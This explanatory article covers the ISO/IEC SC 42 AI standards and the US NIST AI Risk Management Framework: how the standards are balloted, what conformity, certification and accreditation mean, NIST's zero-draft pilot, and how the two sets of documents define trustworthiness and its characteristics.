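# ISO/IEC standards for AI trustworthiness and the voluntary AI risk framework of the United States

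## The bodies, the documents and the basic terms

International standards for artificial intelligence (AI) are documents in which national standards organisations agree on vocabulary, methods and rules for people who build, run or check AI systems. Two Geneva-based bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), issue the best-known ones jointly, so their numbers begin with "ISO/IEC". Some define trustworthy AI, and others describe how to manage its risks. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, processes and records by which an organisation governs its AI. In the United States, a federal agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), released a counterpart, the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), in January 2023.

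The ISO/IEC standards and the US framework are all voluntary. ISO and IEC publish voluntary consensus standards, meaning that an open and balanced body writes them under agreed procedures and nobody has to follow them unless a law or contract makes them binding. Organisations follow them anyway, partly to have something to show customers, insurers and regulators. The main question is whether an organisation's conformity to such a standard gives outsiders grounds for trusting its AI system, and whether they can check those grounds. The answer affects what happens when laws and buyers treat conformity as sufficient grounds for trust.

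### ISO, IEC and SC 42

IEC was founded in 1906 and covers electrical and electronic technology. ISO began work in 1947 and covers nearly everything else. Neither belongs to a government or to the United Nations. Each has one member per country. In ISO, the US member is the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit organisation, and China's is a state body. Computing did not belong clearly to either organisation's field, so in 1987 they set up a joint technical committee, JTC 1, which divides its work among subcommittees. Subcommittee 42 (SC 42) writes the AI standards.

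JTC 1 resolved to create SC 42 in 2017, at a plenary meeting in Vladivostok. The new committee first met in Beijing in April 2018, and one of its earliest resolutions added societal concerns to its programme of work (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan*, 2024). ANSI holds the secretariat, and ISO lists Wael Diab as chair until the end of 2027. As secretariat, ANSI organises meetings, documents and ballots, but the role gives the United States no extra vote. Convenors from other countries lead much of the drafting. As of November 2024, the working group on foundational standards had a Canadian convenor, the group on trustworthiness an Irish one, the group on applications a Japanese one and the group on computational approaches a Chinese one (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024).

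National bodies join ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 either as participating members (P-members), who must vote, or as observers. According to its plan, SC 42 had 65 national members in September 2024, with 40 participating and 25 observing, although another passage of the plan gives 45 P-members. More than 800 experts took part. Organisations such as the European Commission, Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation have liaison status, which lets them read and comment on drafts but not vote.

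A standard starts as a proposal. It goes ahead if two-thirds of the P-members voting approve it and, in a committee as large as SC 42, at least five of them promise to supply experts. A working group then writes drafts and the national bodies send comments. Each body settles its position at home, usually in a "mirror committee" where companies, academics, officials and sometimes consumer groups sit together. The decisive ballot, the enquiry vote, comes on the Draft International Standard, and every national member of ISO and IEC may take part in it. The draft has to meet two conditions:

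- at least two-thirds of the votes that P-members cast are in favour;
- no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against.

Abstentions do not count, and neither do negative votes submitted without technical reasons. Suppose 30 P-members vote, 21 for the draft and nine against. The draft meets the first condition with 70 per cent in favour, but on those votes alone it fails the second because 30 per cent are negative. If six other national bodies also vote in favour, the negative share drops to nine out of 36, or 25 per cent, and the draft passes. If the text then needs technical changes, the national bodies vote again on a final draft under the same thresholds.

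A standard can therefore pass by "consensus" even if a fifth of the voting countries oppose it, provided that the committee has tried to resolve their objections. The ballot shows only that national bodies accept the text. Experts can vote for a risk-management procedure without any trial showing that organisations that use it have fewer accidents.

### Document types, requirements and guidance

SC 42 produces three types of document. An international standard has gone through the full procedure above, and national bodies review it at least every five years. A technical specification suits a subject that is still developing, or one on which the members cannot yet agree on a full standard. It needs approval from two-thirds of the P-members voting, and a review follows within three years. A technical report is purely informative and may not contain requirements. It surveys a field or collects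 examples, and a simple majority of the P-members voting can approve it.

The word "requirement" has a narrow meaning here. ISO and IEC reserve the verb "shall" for provisions that an organisation must meet before it can claim conformity, and "should" for guidance. Two invented sentences show the difference:

- Requirement: "The organisation shall keep a record of every AI risk assessment."
- Guidance: "The organisation should consult the people whom the AI system affects."

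An auditor can ask to see the records, and if one is missing the organisation does not conform. An organisation that ignores the advice to consult others can still claim conformity. Even "shall" creates no legal duty by itself. It binds only organisations that want to claim conformity or have signed a contract that obliges them to.

A document's type does not indicate whether it contains requirements or guidance. ISO/IEC 23894, on risk management, is a full international standard but contains only guidance, so it gives companies no basis for advertising themselves as "certified to ISO/IEC 23894". A technical specification may also contain requirements, and SC 42 is drafting one on functional safety, ISO/IEC TS 22440, whose first part is titled "Requirements".

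Seven documents matter most for what follows.

| Document | Type and year | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | International standard, 2022 | Concepts and terminology of AI | Current; two amendments under way |
| ISO/IEC TR 24028 | Technical report, 2020 | Overview of trustworthiness in AI | Current |
| ISO/IEC TS 5723 | Technical specification, 2022 | Vocabulary of trustworthiness | First edition; review fell due in 2025 |
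| ISO/IEC 23894 | International standard, 2023 | Guidance on managing AI risk | Current |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | International standard, 2023 | Requirements for an AI management system | Current; implementation guide under way |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | International standard, 2025 | Guidance on assessing the impact of AI systems | Current |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | International standard, 2025 | Requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems | Current |

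In this table, only ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 42006 set requirements for organisations to meet. ISO/IEC 42001 applies to any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI, and ISO/IEC 42006 applies to the firms that audit and certify those organisations.

JTC 1 issued TS 5723 directly, outside SC 42. The status of the other six comes from ISO's work programme as shown in June 2026, which listed no replacement editions in preparation. Only the terminology standard is being amended. Its 2022 text appeared a few months before ChatGPT, and a first amendment, on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content), had completed its enquiry vote by June 2026. A second amendment and a separate part on healthcare were at the earliest drafting stage, as was ISO/IEC 42003, the guide to putting ISO/IEC 42001 into practice.

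### NIST and the AI RMF

NIST, a non-regulatory agency within the US Department of Commerce, develops measurement methods, reference materials and guidelines. It cannot license AI products, inspect companies or fine them. Congress directed it to write an AI risk framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. According to NIST's *Executive Summary*, the agency issued a formal request for information, held three workshops and took public comments on a concept paper and two drafts. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* reports that the work took 18 months and involved more than 240 contributing organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government. NIST released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023. NIST also calls the framework a consensus resource, but no national bodies voted on it, and NIST decided on the final text.

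The core of the AI RMF consists of four functions. "Govern" applies to the whole organisation and covers its policies, lines of responsibility and staff training. The other three can apply to a particular AI system. "Map" means establishing what the system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. "Measure" means testing and tracking the risks found, and "manage" means deciding which of them to treat first, acting on them, and continuing to monitor after the system is in use.

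Each function has categories, which are divided into subcategories. There are 72 subcategories: 19 under govern, 18 under map, 22 under measure and 13 under manage. *NIST AI RMF 1.0* (Saxton, 2026) also counts 72 in a line-by-line comparison with another set of controls. Most subcategories are short descriptions of an outcome. In the first, Govern 1.1, an organisation understands, manages and documents the legal and regulatory requirements that apply to its AI. The framework does not specify how thorough the documentation has to be, because it has neither "shall" clauses nor a pass mark. An organisation may adopt all 72 subcategories or only those that suit it.

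NIST issues no certificate for the AI RMF. In the chapter *Effectiveness of the AI RMF*, it encourages users to evaluate periodically whether the framework has improved their ability to manage AI risks, and it defers measuring whether the framework makes AI systems more trustworthy to "future NIST activities". A company that says it follows the AI RMF may well be doing careful work, but outsiders have no agreed test for checking this, and two companies can make the same claim after doing very different things.

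Version 1.0 was still current in early December 2026. NIST is revising it, as the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed, and in August 2026 a notice on the agency's site said that a revised version was in progress. Some web pages give the impression that the successor is already out. *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026) has the new number in its headline, but its second paragraph states that no single document of that name exists. NIST has also published supplements that add to version 1.0 without replacing it, including a July 2024 profile for generative AI that describes the particular risks of such systems and suggests actions against them. In April 2026 the agency released a concept note for another profile, for operators of critical infrastructure, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page.

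Readers who look up the framework may also be confused by a change in terminology. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. NIST's topic page on AI is titled *Super intelligence* (2017), but it still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under the old name.

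### Conformity, audit, certification and accreditation

People often use these four words loosely, and a good deal depends on keeping them apart.

Conformity means that an organisation, product or process fulfils the requirements of a standard. An organisation can declare its own conformity, so a claim of conformity does not imply that anyone else has checked it.

An audit is a systematic, documented examination in which people independent of the work collect evidence and compare it with set criteria, such as the requirements of a standard. The auditors may come from another department of the same organisation, a customer or an outside firm.

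Certification is a written statement by an independent body that an organisation, product or process meets a standard's requirements. Certification bodies issue these statements, not ISO, and many are commercial firms whose clients pay for the audit.

Accreditation is formal recognition that a certification body is competent to certify against a given standard. An accreditation body grants this recognition, and in many countries the government appoints a single organisation to do so.

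*A blueprint has to choose* (Saxton, 2026) reports that the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) accredited BSI in January 2026 to certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. UKAS thereby vouched for BSI's competence to audit a client, such as a hospital or software company, and certify that its AI management system meets the standard. BSI is also the British member of ISO, so it both helps write standards and sells certificates against them. This is common among national standards bodies and is one reason a separate accreditor matters.

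In such a case, BSI certifies the client's management system. Certifying AI systems themselves would need different criteria and a different kind of scheme. SC 42 is working on guidance for designing such a scheme, ISO/IEC 42007. As of June 2026, ISO had registered it as a draft awaiting its enquiry vote.

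## Why and how the US framework uses international standards

NIST wrote the AI RMF itself, but it had to consider what ISO and IEC had already published. Under long-standing federal policy, agencies prefer standards from voluntary consensus bodies to their own. When Congress ordered the AI RMF, it also gave an instruction specifically about international standards.

### The statutes and Circular A-119

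Section 12(d) of the *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995* sets the general rule that U.S. federal agencies "shall use technical standards that are developed or adopted by voluntary consensus standards bodies" to carry out their policies. Agencies must also consult these bodies and, when it is in the public interest and fits their missions and budgets, "participate with such bodies in the development of technical standards". NIST staff therefore have a legal reason to sit on standards committees and to use the standards those committees publish.

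An agency can depart from the rule if following it would be "inconsistent with applicable law or otherwise impractical", but its head must explain why to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees the agencies' spending and management. This requirement still applies, and NIST published the reports for the 2024 fiscal year in its *Twenty-Eighth Annual Report on Federal Agency Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards* (2025).

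Congress defined technical standards as "performance-based or design-specific technical specifications and related management systems practices". The phrase "management systems practices" seems to extend the rule beyond things like plug dimensions and test methods to ISO/IEC 42001, which concerns how an organisation runs itself. A federal agency that needs rules for governing its own AI therefore has a reason to look at that standard before writing something new. The Act puts no duty on private companies.

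Before the Act, OMB had given agencies much the same standing instruction in Circular A-119. ANSI quotes the 1993 version, under which the government was to "rely on voluntary standards, both domestic and international, whenever feasible". According to a later text of the circular on NIST's website (2021), Congress passed section 12(d) to put this policy into law. OMB issued the current version in January 2016. It also applies to conformity assessment, including certification, and the trade publication The Auditor reads it as favouring private-sector schemes over government ones where feasible.

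The legal basis for the AI RMF is the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which also required NIST to establish common definitions for aspects of trustworthiness and to align the framework with international standards "as appropriate". That qualifier allows NIST to adopt an ISO definition, adapt it or not use it at all.

Timing also limited what NIST could align with. When it released the AI RMF in January 2023, it could borrow vocabulary from the ISO/IEC terminology standard, published the previous summer, but ISO and IEC had not yet published any requirements for managing AI. Their guidance on AI risk, ISO/IEC 23894, came out the next month, and ISO/IEC 42001, which sets such requirements, came out in December.

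### ISO texts in the AI RMF

ISO material appears in the AI RMF mostly as definitions. NIST takes "social responsibility" from ISO 26000, a general guidance standard from 2010, and "sustainability" and "professional responsibility" from ISO/IEC TR 24368, SC 42's technical report on ethical and societal concerns. NIST's description of an AI system combines the ISO/IEC definition with one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), but omits the ISO/IEC condition that humans define the system's objectives. NIST also says it will continue to align the framework with applicable international standards in future updates.

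Shared definitions help a company that works in several countries because its engineers and lawyers can use one set of terms for both frameworks. Using ISO's definitions does not bind a company to ISO's requirements, and an auditor would not count defining "AI system" as ISO does as conformity with ISO/IEC 42001.

### US participation in SC 42

The US mirror committee for SC 42 is INCITS/AI, the AI committee of the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards. It decides the US position and can propose new standards. The private sector leads the committee, and NIST takes part alongside companies and other organisations. Members pay an annual fee.

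NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) said the agency expected to have no more influence over a resulting standard than a typical contributor to a national body. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) still called NIST "just one voice among many", but added that it expected to "contribute heavily". NIST's formal position is the same in both. In practice, though, an organisation that has written the first complete text has an advantage, since everyone else begins by commenting on that text.

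### The zero drafts

NIST announced its AI Standards Zero Drafts pilot project in March 2025. A zero draft is a full draft of a standard written before any standards body has taken up the work. In *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, Dunietz calls the pilot "a pre-standardization effort explicitly meant to feed into formal standards development".

NIST started it because people it consulted kept raising two problems. AI standards take too long to write, and many of the experts whose knowledge they need never join a standards committee. Solving both at once is difficult, because wider consultation usually takes more time. NIST's answer is to consult early, when anyone can send an email or host a listening session without becoming a committee member. The text then goes through these steps:

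1. NIST chooses a topic after asking for suggestions, and publishes an outline.
2. It writes a full draft, takes comments and revises.
3. It submits the result to INCITS/AI, which decides whether to propose it to SC 42.
4. If SC 42 accepts the proposal, the usual drafting and ballots follow, and the text may change a good deal.

NIST proposed four topics and chose two, testing and documentation. It set aside the other two, which were technical measures against the risks of synthetic content, such as watermarks, and terms for the parts of AI systems.

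#### Testing

The testing text is only an outline so far. NIST plans a general standard on testing, evaluation, verification and validation, with a layout modelled on ISO/IEC 42001 and an existing software testing standard. It would explain how an organisation should choose and plan its checks but would not prescribe methods, because NIST thinks these are changing too fast.

Much of the outline defines terms. Evaluation means finding out how far something meets a set of criteria. Verification and validation are evaluations with particular goals, and NIST bases its definitions of both on ISO 9000, the ISO vocabulary for quality management. A supplier verifies that a system meets a client's specifications, while a buyer validates that the system meets the needs of the buyer's own business. Validation therefore requires knowing how the buyer will use the system. Testing is evaluation by a strictly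 specified, repeatable procedure, such as counting how many questions from a fixed set a system answers correctly. User interviews can be part of an evaluation but are not tests in this sense.

The outline is frank about the limits of such work:

- Formal verification of large models, meaning mathematical proof that they meet a specification, is not generally achievable.
- Many results are probabilities or tendencies, and they can go out of date as the system or its surroundings change.
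- A system that works well under evaluation may behave differently once people use it.
- Some disputed goals, including some that concern ethical behaviour, may never be fully open to testing.

NIST also warns against measuring the wrong thing. An organisation that checks only the security of a model learns little about the servers and software around it, so its findings do not describe the security of the whole system. A test report should therefore state what the evaluators could not measure, how uncertain the results are and why they chose their methods. A standard along these lines would help outsiders read and compare test reports but, like the AI RMF, would set no pass mark.

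#### Documentation

The documentation text is further along. NIST released the full draft by Amironesei and Dunietz in July 2026. It covers what developers publish about datasets and AI models, such as how they obtained the data and evaluated the model, and it applies even when the dataset or model itself is secret.

The draft begins with what documentation can affect, such as staff workload, release speed, the protection of business secrets and public trust. Amironesei and Dunietz do not sort these effects into benefits and drawbacks, because one developer may be glad if others build on its model while another may not want that. They then give guidance on writing good documentation and on conflicts between its aims. A fuller document is more informative but harder to keep up to date, and evaluation results that help a customer choose a model can also help an attacker.

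The draft's requirements are in two templates, one for datasets and one for models. Organisations can extend the templates through "profiles", and the draft includes a default profile for each template. The advice on process is only guidance.

This would let outsiders check, without hiring an auditor, whether a company's published document contains the entries the template requires. They would have more trouble checking whether those entries are true. The draft's guidance addresses correctness, but a reader who has only the document cannot tell whether the developer described its training data accurately.

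Its scope is also narrower than NIST first intended. The original topic included documentation of whole AI systems, but NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025) limited it to datasets and models. The July 2026 draft has the same limit, so it leaves out, for example, the separate filters that check a chatbot's answers before users see them. Amironesei and Dunietz explain that there is too little literature on documenting whole systems to base a standard on.

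The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil liberties group, disagrees. According to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*, the group found several research frameworks for documenting systems and argued that many of the most significant risks come from the way components interact. Both sides may be right about the literature, since a field can have several research proposals and no settled practice. But the group has the stronger argument about what matters to someone deciding whether to trust a product, because people use whole systems, and a document about the model alone leaves out parts that affect what the system does to them.

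#### Where the drafts stand

Neither text appears to have reached INCITS/AI and begun the formal process by early December 2026, 21 months after the pilot was announced. Comments on the documentation draft closed on 16 September, and NIST had said that the next revision might be the final one. The testing text was still an outline when NIST updated the project's page at the end of July. The pilot is meant to save time, and NIST's work may shorten the drafting in SC 42 if the committee takes up the texts, but no completed case yet shows whether it does.

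### Changes in US policy

NIST published a plan for global engagement on AI standards in July 2024, under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The plan listed terminology, testing, and transparency about data and systems among the subjects ready for standards, and all three were later suggested as possible zero drafts. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. His administration remained interested in international standards, but the official reasons shifted towards competition.

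Slides that NIST (2026) showed its outside advisory committee in March illustrate the shift. They present the zero drafts as a response to the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which calls for the United States to use its position in standards bodies to "vigorously advocate for international AI governance approaches that promote innovation". One aim of the NIST laboratory that works on AI measurement and standards is to "position the U.S. to dominate in the AI technical standards arena". SC 42's voting rules make it hard for any country to dominate alone, since even a draft written entirely by NIST needs the support of many other countries.

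The Action Plan ordered NIST to revise the AI RMF to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". FedScoop, a government technology news outlet, connected the order to a wider effort against what the administration regards as ideological bias in AI.

How far this will separate the AI RMF from ISO's texts depends on how NIST reads the order. Govern 3, a category of the "govern" function, explicitly mentions workforce diversity, equity and inclusion, so NIST can hardly leave it as it is. It is less clear whether other passages must change. Under Measure 2.12, organisations assess the environmental impact of training and running AI models, and the definition of sustainability that NIST took from SC 42's report covers environmental and social conditions, but neither passage mentions climate change. If NIST removes only the listed words, most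 of the shared vocabulary will remain. If it also removes the subjects, the AI RMF will no longer cover some matters that SC 42 includes in its work on societal concerns, and companies that follow both will have to rely on ISO alone for those matters. The 2020 instruction to align the two is still law, but the phrase "as appropriate" leaves NIST free to choose either reading.

The September 2026 order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" causes a more basic vocabulary problem. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin from early November, uses "super intelligence (SI) incidents" to mean attacks on today's AI systems and harm from their misuse or malfunction. Giella (2026) points out in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that AI developers typically use the word for a hypothetical intellect beyond human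 abilities. ISO/IEC 22989 defines terms for artificial intelligence, and the July documentation draft relies on those definitions. NIST will probably have to keep "artificial intelligence" in anything it sends to SC 42, or other countries' experts will ask it to change the term back.

#### CAISI and standards for agents

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, does much of NIST's newer standards work. It evaluates American and foreign models, with an emphasis on national security, and writes voluntary guidelines for such evaluations. Its stated aims include shaping "the international environment to support the adoption of U.S. AI". By late November 2026 its abbreviation had changed to CAISSI, which appears in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

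In February 2026 the center launched an initiative on standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, such as writing software or buying goods. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* explains that if agents are unreliable or cannot work with one another and with outside systems, developers may face a fragmented market and customers may be slow to adopt them. The initiative has three lines of work. NIST encourages industry to write standards and promotes US leadership in international bodies. With the National Science Foundation, it supports open-source protocols, the shared technical rules agents use to communicate. It also researches security and ways to establish an agent's identity.

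The initiative does not depend on ISO in the way the zero drafts do. According to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the agency will look for gaps in existing standards and write voluntary guidelines to inform industry's work. Some of the results may go to SC 42. An open-source protocol, however, can spread as soon as enough developers adopt it, without a vote by national bodies. This is quicker, which may be necessary for agent protocols, but governments, trade unions and consumer groups do not get the opportunities to comment that they have in SC 42.

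### Common rules or double influence

Supporters of close ties between NIST and the international bodies argue that common standards prevent conflicting rules. NIST reports that the people it consulted want AI standards soon, partly to stop governance frameworks from fragmenting. A developer that sells in ten countries would rather prepare one set of documents than a separate set for each. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial "Zero Draft" for AI Documentation* (2026) also reports NIST's argument that ready-made templates help organisations that lack the resources to develop their own.

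Business groups also support the arrangement. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business federation, Richards (2025) praised the zero-draft process in *C TEC Comment Zero Draft TEVV* as a way to create voluntary standards "grounded in industry expertise". In comments on the documentation text, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) called NIST's role in bringing government and industry together to write such drafts "essential to maintaining U.S. leadership in AI". This argument can work against the one about conflicting rules, because other countries have less reason to accept a common standard meant to keep the United States ahead than one that suits everyone.

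Most of the evidence for the benefits is testimony from organisations that expect to gain from them. Amironesei and Dunietz write that many stakeholders, "most notably from industry", expect standard documentation to save time and effort. This is plausible, since companies should know how much work their documentation takes, but NIST has not measured the savings. Saving developers time and effort also would not necessarily better protect the people their systems affect.

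One objection to the same arrangement is that it gives well-funded firms double influence. A large company can comment on NIST's outline, comment again on the draft, and then send an employee to INCITS/AI when the text gets there. It may also have staff on the mirror committees of other countries where it has offices. NIST also collects ideas for the zero drafts through its AI Consortium, which has more than 290 member organisations. A small charity may be able to send only one email. Every stage is open, so none of this breaks a rule, but taking part in all of them requires time and money that few public-interest groups have.

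The zero drafts reduce this inequality at the first stage, where commenting is free and the Center for Democracy & Technology could comment alongside the Chamber. They do less to reduce it at later stages. ISO lists the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law as a liaison organisation to SC 42's working groups, but the TIC Council, the trade association of testing, inspection and certification companies, has the same status. Its members can earn money from auditing against SC 42's standards.

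The procedure alone does not show whether firms have used their access to weaken a standard. Outsiders can investigate this in part, because comments on the zero drafts are public and anyone can compare what a company asked for with what NIST then wrote. SC 42 keeps its working documents behind a user account, so it is much harder to trace changes at that stage to the company that wanted them.

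## Trustworthiness as ISO defines it and as NIST describes it

The AI RMF takes many definitions from ISO, but not the definition of trustworthiness. ISO and IEC define trustworthiness as the ability to meet people's expectations of a system in a way that can be checked. NIST gives no one-sentence definition and instead lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system.

### The ISO definition

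In ISO/IEC TR 24028, trustworthiness is the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Overview of Trustworthiness in Artificial Intelligence* (2022) is an identical adoption of this technical report. Three notes accompany the definition, which is entry 3.42:

- Different characteristics matter depending on the context or sector and on the product, data and technology. They need verification to ensure that expectations are met.
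- Examples are reliability, availability, resilience, security, privacy, safety, accountability, transparency, integrity, authenticity, quality and usability.
- Services, products, technology, data and information can all be trustworthy, and so, in the context of governance, can organisations.

The definition is very general because it had to suit more than AI. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Trustworthiness* (2026), an advisory group proposed it in 2019 as a common definition for all of JTC 1, after reviewing related work by committees inside and outside ISO and IEC. ISO/IEC's later *Trustworthiness* (2022), numbered TS 5723, uses the same sentence. ISO/IEC 22989 does too, with "stakeholder" in place of "stakeholders'", according to Jeon's *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a comparison of definitions prepared for SC 42's working group on trustworthiness.

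TR 24028 defines a stakeholder as anyone who can affect a decision or activity, is affected by it, or believes they are. For a program that screens job applications, this includes the employer, the vendor and every applicant. Its passage on risk management also includes society at large and the environment. TR 24028 does not explain how to choose between these parties.

It also does not define "expectation", although its vocabulary has 49 entries. The word can mean a prediction or a demand. Job applicants may predict that the program will treat them unfairly and still demand that it treat them fairly. If it treats them unfairly, it meets their expectations only in the first sense. The definition is useful only if "expectation" means a demand, which readers have to infer.

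The list of characteristics is open, and TR 24028 defines only six of the twelve it names. TS 5723 adds accuracy, robustness and controllability, and defines all 15. Controllability means that a human or another external agent can intervene in the system's functioning. Neither list includes fairness or explainability. TR 24028 does discuss fairness, meaning the absence of inappropriate bias, in a passage on machine learning, but an organisation that works only from the definition and its notes could easily miss it.

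The word "verifiable" separates trustworthiness from trust. TR 24028 defines trust as the degree of confidence users or other stakeholders have that a system will behave as intended. People can have great confidence in a bad system, perhaps because it comes from a famous company or writes in a friendly tone. Trustworthiness requires evidence, and a fourth note in TS 5723 explains that verifiability includes being measurable and being demonstrable by objective evidence.

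The definition does not specify who must be able to verify that a system meets expectations. On a literal reading, a system is trustworthy even if only the developer's own engineers can see the test results that show this. That is a serious gap for customers and the public, who need evidence that they, or someone they have reason to rely on, can examine.

TR 24028 also excludes levels of trustworthiness from its scope, so it gives no basis for calling a product "level 3" or for ranking two products. It treats trustworthiness both as a requirement on a system and as an ongoing process within an organisation. This double use can mislead, because a company may run a careful process and still release a system that fails its users.

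### The seven characteristics in the AI RMF

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the chapter of the AI RMF on this subject, begins with the idea that trustworthy systems often need to satisfy many criteria that interested parties value. This is close to "stakeholders' expectations", although NIST does not make verifiability part of the general description. The seven characteristics are:

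1. valid and reliable;
2. safe;
3. secure and resilient;
4. accountable and transparent;
5. explainable and interpretable;
6. privacy-enhanced;
7. fair, with harmful bias managed.

NIST treats validity and reliability as a necessary condition for the other characteristics of trustworthiness. A tumour detector that misses most tumours is not trustworthy, even if it protects patients' data well. Accountability and transparency relate to all the other characteristics. NIST points out that it is difficult to tell whether an opaque system is accurate, secure or fair, although transparency does not give a system these qualities.

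Several of the seven contain more than one term. The table shows where NIST's wording for each comes from.

| Term | Meaning in the AI RMF | Origin of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | Confirming by objective evidence that a system fulfils the requirements for a specific intended use | Quoted from ISO 9000 |
| Reliability | Performing as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions | Quoted from TS 5723 |
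| Accuracy | Closeness of results to true values or to values accepted as true | Quoted from TS 5723 |
| Robustness | Maintaining performance in a variety of circumstances | Quoted from TS 5723 |
| Safety | Not endangering life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions | Quoted from TS 5723 |
| Resilience | Withstanding unexpected events and changes, or degrading safely and gracefully | Adapted from TS 5723 |
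| Security | Maintaining confidentiality, integrity and availability by preventing unauthorised access and use | NIST's own |
| Accountability | No separate definition; it presupposes transparency | NIST's own |
| Transparency | How far information about a system and its outputs is available to people who interact with it | NIST's own |
| Explainability | A representation of the mechanisms by which a system operates | NIST's own |
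| Interpretability | The meaning of a system's output in the context of its purpose | NIST's own |
| Privacy | Norms and practices that help to safeguard autonomy, identity and dignity | NIST's own |
| Fairness | Concern for equality and equity, including action on harmful bias and discrimination | NIST's own |

The reliability wording is in TS 5723. The chapter attributes it to "the same standard" as the definition of validation, which is ISO 9000, but then cites TS 5723.

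NIST used ISO's definitions for the terms closest to traditional engineering and mostly wrote its own for those about people's rights and understanding. This is only partly because ISO definitions were missing. TS 5723 does not list fairness, explainability or interpretability among its characteristics, but it does define privacy, security, accountability and transparency. It defines privacy as freedom from intrusion into a person's private life or affairs. NIST's description is broader because it also covers people's control over facets of their identity, such as their bodies, data and reputation.

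NIST warns that standards of fairness are hard to define because perceptions of fairness differ between cultures and applications. It also distinguishes fairness from the absence of harmful bias. For example, a system's predictions may be roughly balanced across demographic groups while people with disabilities cannot use it. NIST sorts bias into three categories: systemic bias, in institutions and society; computational and statistical bias, often from unrepresentative samples; and human-cognitive bias, in how people interpret information. All three can arise without intent to discriminate.

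This part of the chapter uses the word "equity", so it could change in the revision that the White House ordered. NIST still relies on the list, and its planned profile for critical infrastructure will use the characteristics as the AI RMF defines them.

### Differences among the ISO documents

ISO has one definition of trustworthiness but several definitions for many of its components. Two companies can therefore both follow ISO terminology and mean different things by "reliable" or "safe".

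TR 24028 defines reliability as the "property of consistent intended behaviour and results", a phrase from an information security standard. ISO/IEC kept this definition in TS 5723 but marked it as the cybersecurity meaning, and added a second definition, for systems, which NIST quotes. The second definition is easier to test because it requires a time interval and stated conditions. For example, a supplier could promise that a system will run for 30 days without failure at up to 1,000 requests an hour.

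The two definitions can also lead to different conclusions. Suppose a chatbot answers the same question differently each time, and every answer meets the buyer's requirements. The chatbot may be reliable under the definition for systems because it performs as required, but whether its behaviour is "consistent" is debatable.

The definitions of safety differ more. TR 24028 defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", so somebody has to judge how much risk is tolerable. Electropedia's *safety* (2023), an entry in the IEC's online vocabulary, has nearly the same definition for electrical energy storage systems and adds that the judgement should be made case by case. Under the TS 5723 definition, which NIST quotes, a system is safe if, "under defined conditions", it does not lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. This definition does not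 mention tolerable risk.

A surgical robot, for example, may carry a small risk of injuring patients that doctors and patients accept because the operation saves lives. The robot can still be safe under TR 24028. Read literally, TS 5723 is stricter, and the robot would not count as safe because it sometimes endangers health even when surgeons use it exactly as planned. But TS 5723 is also narrower, because it covers only what happens under the defined conditions.

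The wording of the safety definition in TS 5723 goes back to a 1998 ISO/IEC standard. That standard, quoted in SEBoK's *Safety (glossary)* (2025), part of an online reference work on systems engineering, defined safety as an "expectation" that a system would not endanger anyone. TS 5723 calls it a "property" instead, which is an improvement because a system's safety does not depend on what people expect.

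The definition of robustness, by contrast, became weaker. In ISO/IEC 22989, a robust system maintains its performance under "any circumstances", which no real system can do. A camera-based system, for example, will fail if someone covers the lens. TS 5723 changes this to "a variety of circumstances", which is achievable but vague, since a supplier might test only two kinds of weather and claim to meet it. NIST quotes the TS 5723 wording and adds that a robust system should minimise potential harm to people when it operates in an unexpected setting.

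The terms for understanding an AI system are the most likely to cause confusion. For NIST, transparency can answer "what happened", explainability can answer "how" the system made a decision, and interpretability can answer "why" it made that decision. In ISO/IEC 22989, however, explainability is meant to answer "Why?" by expressing the important factors behind a result in a way that humans can understand. Jeon also lists an ISO/IEC report on testing AI, TR 29119-11, which defines interpretability as the level of understanding of how the underlying technology works. That definition is close to what NIST calls explainability.

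If a lender's system is explainable in the sense of ISO/IEC 22989, an applicant who was refused a loan would learn which factors counted most, such as income or missed payments. In NIST's sense, the explanation could be a description of how the model works, which might help an engineer more than the applicant. A contract that requires an "explainable" system should therefore name the document whose definition applies.

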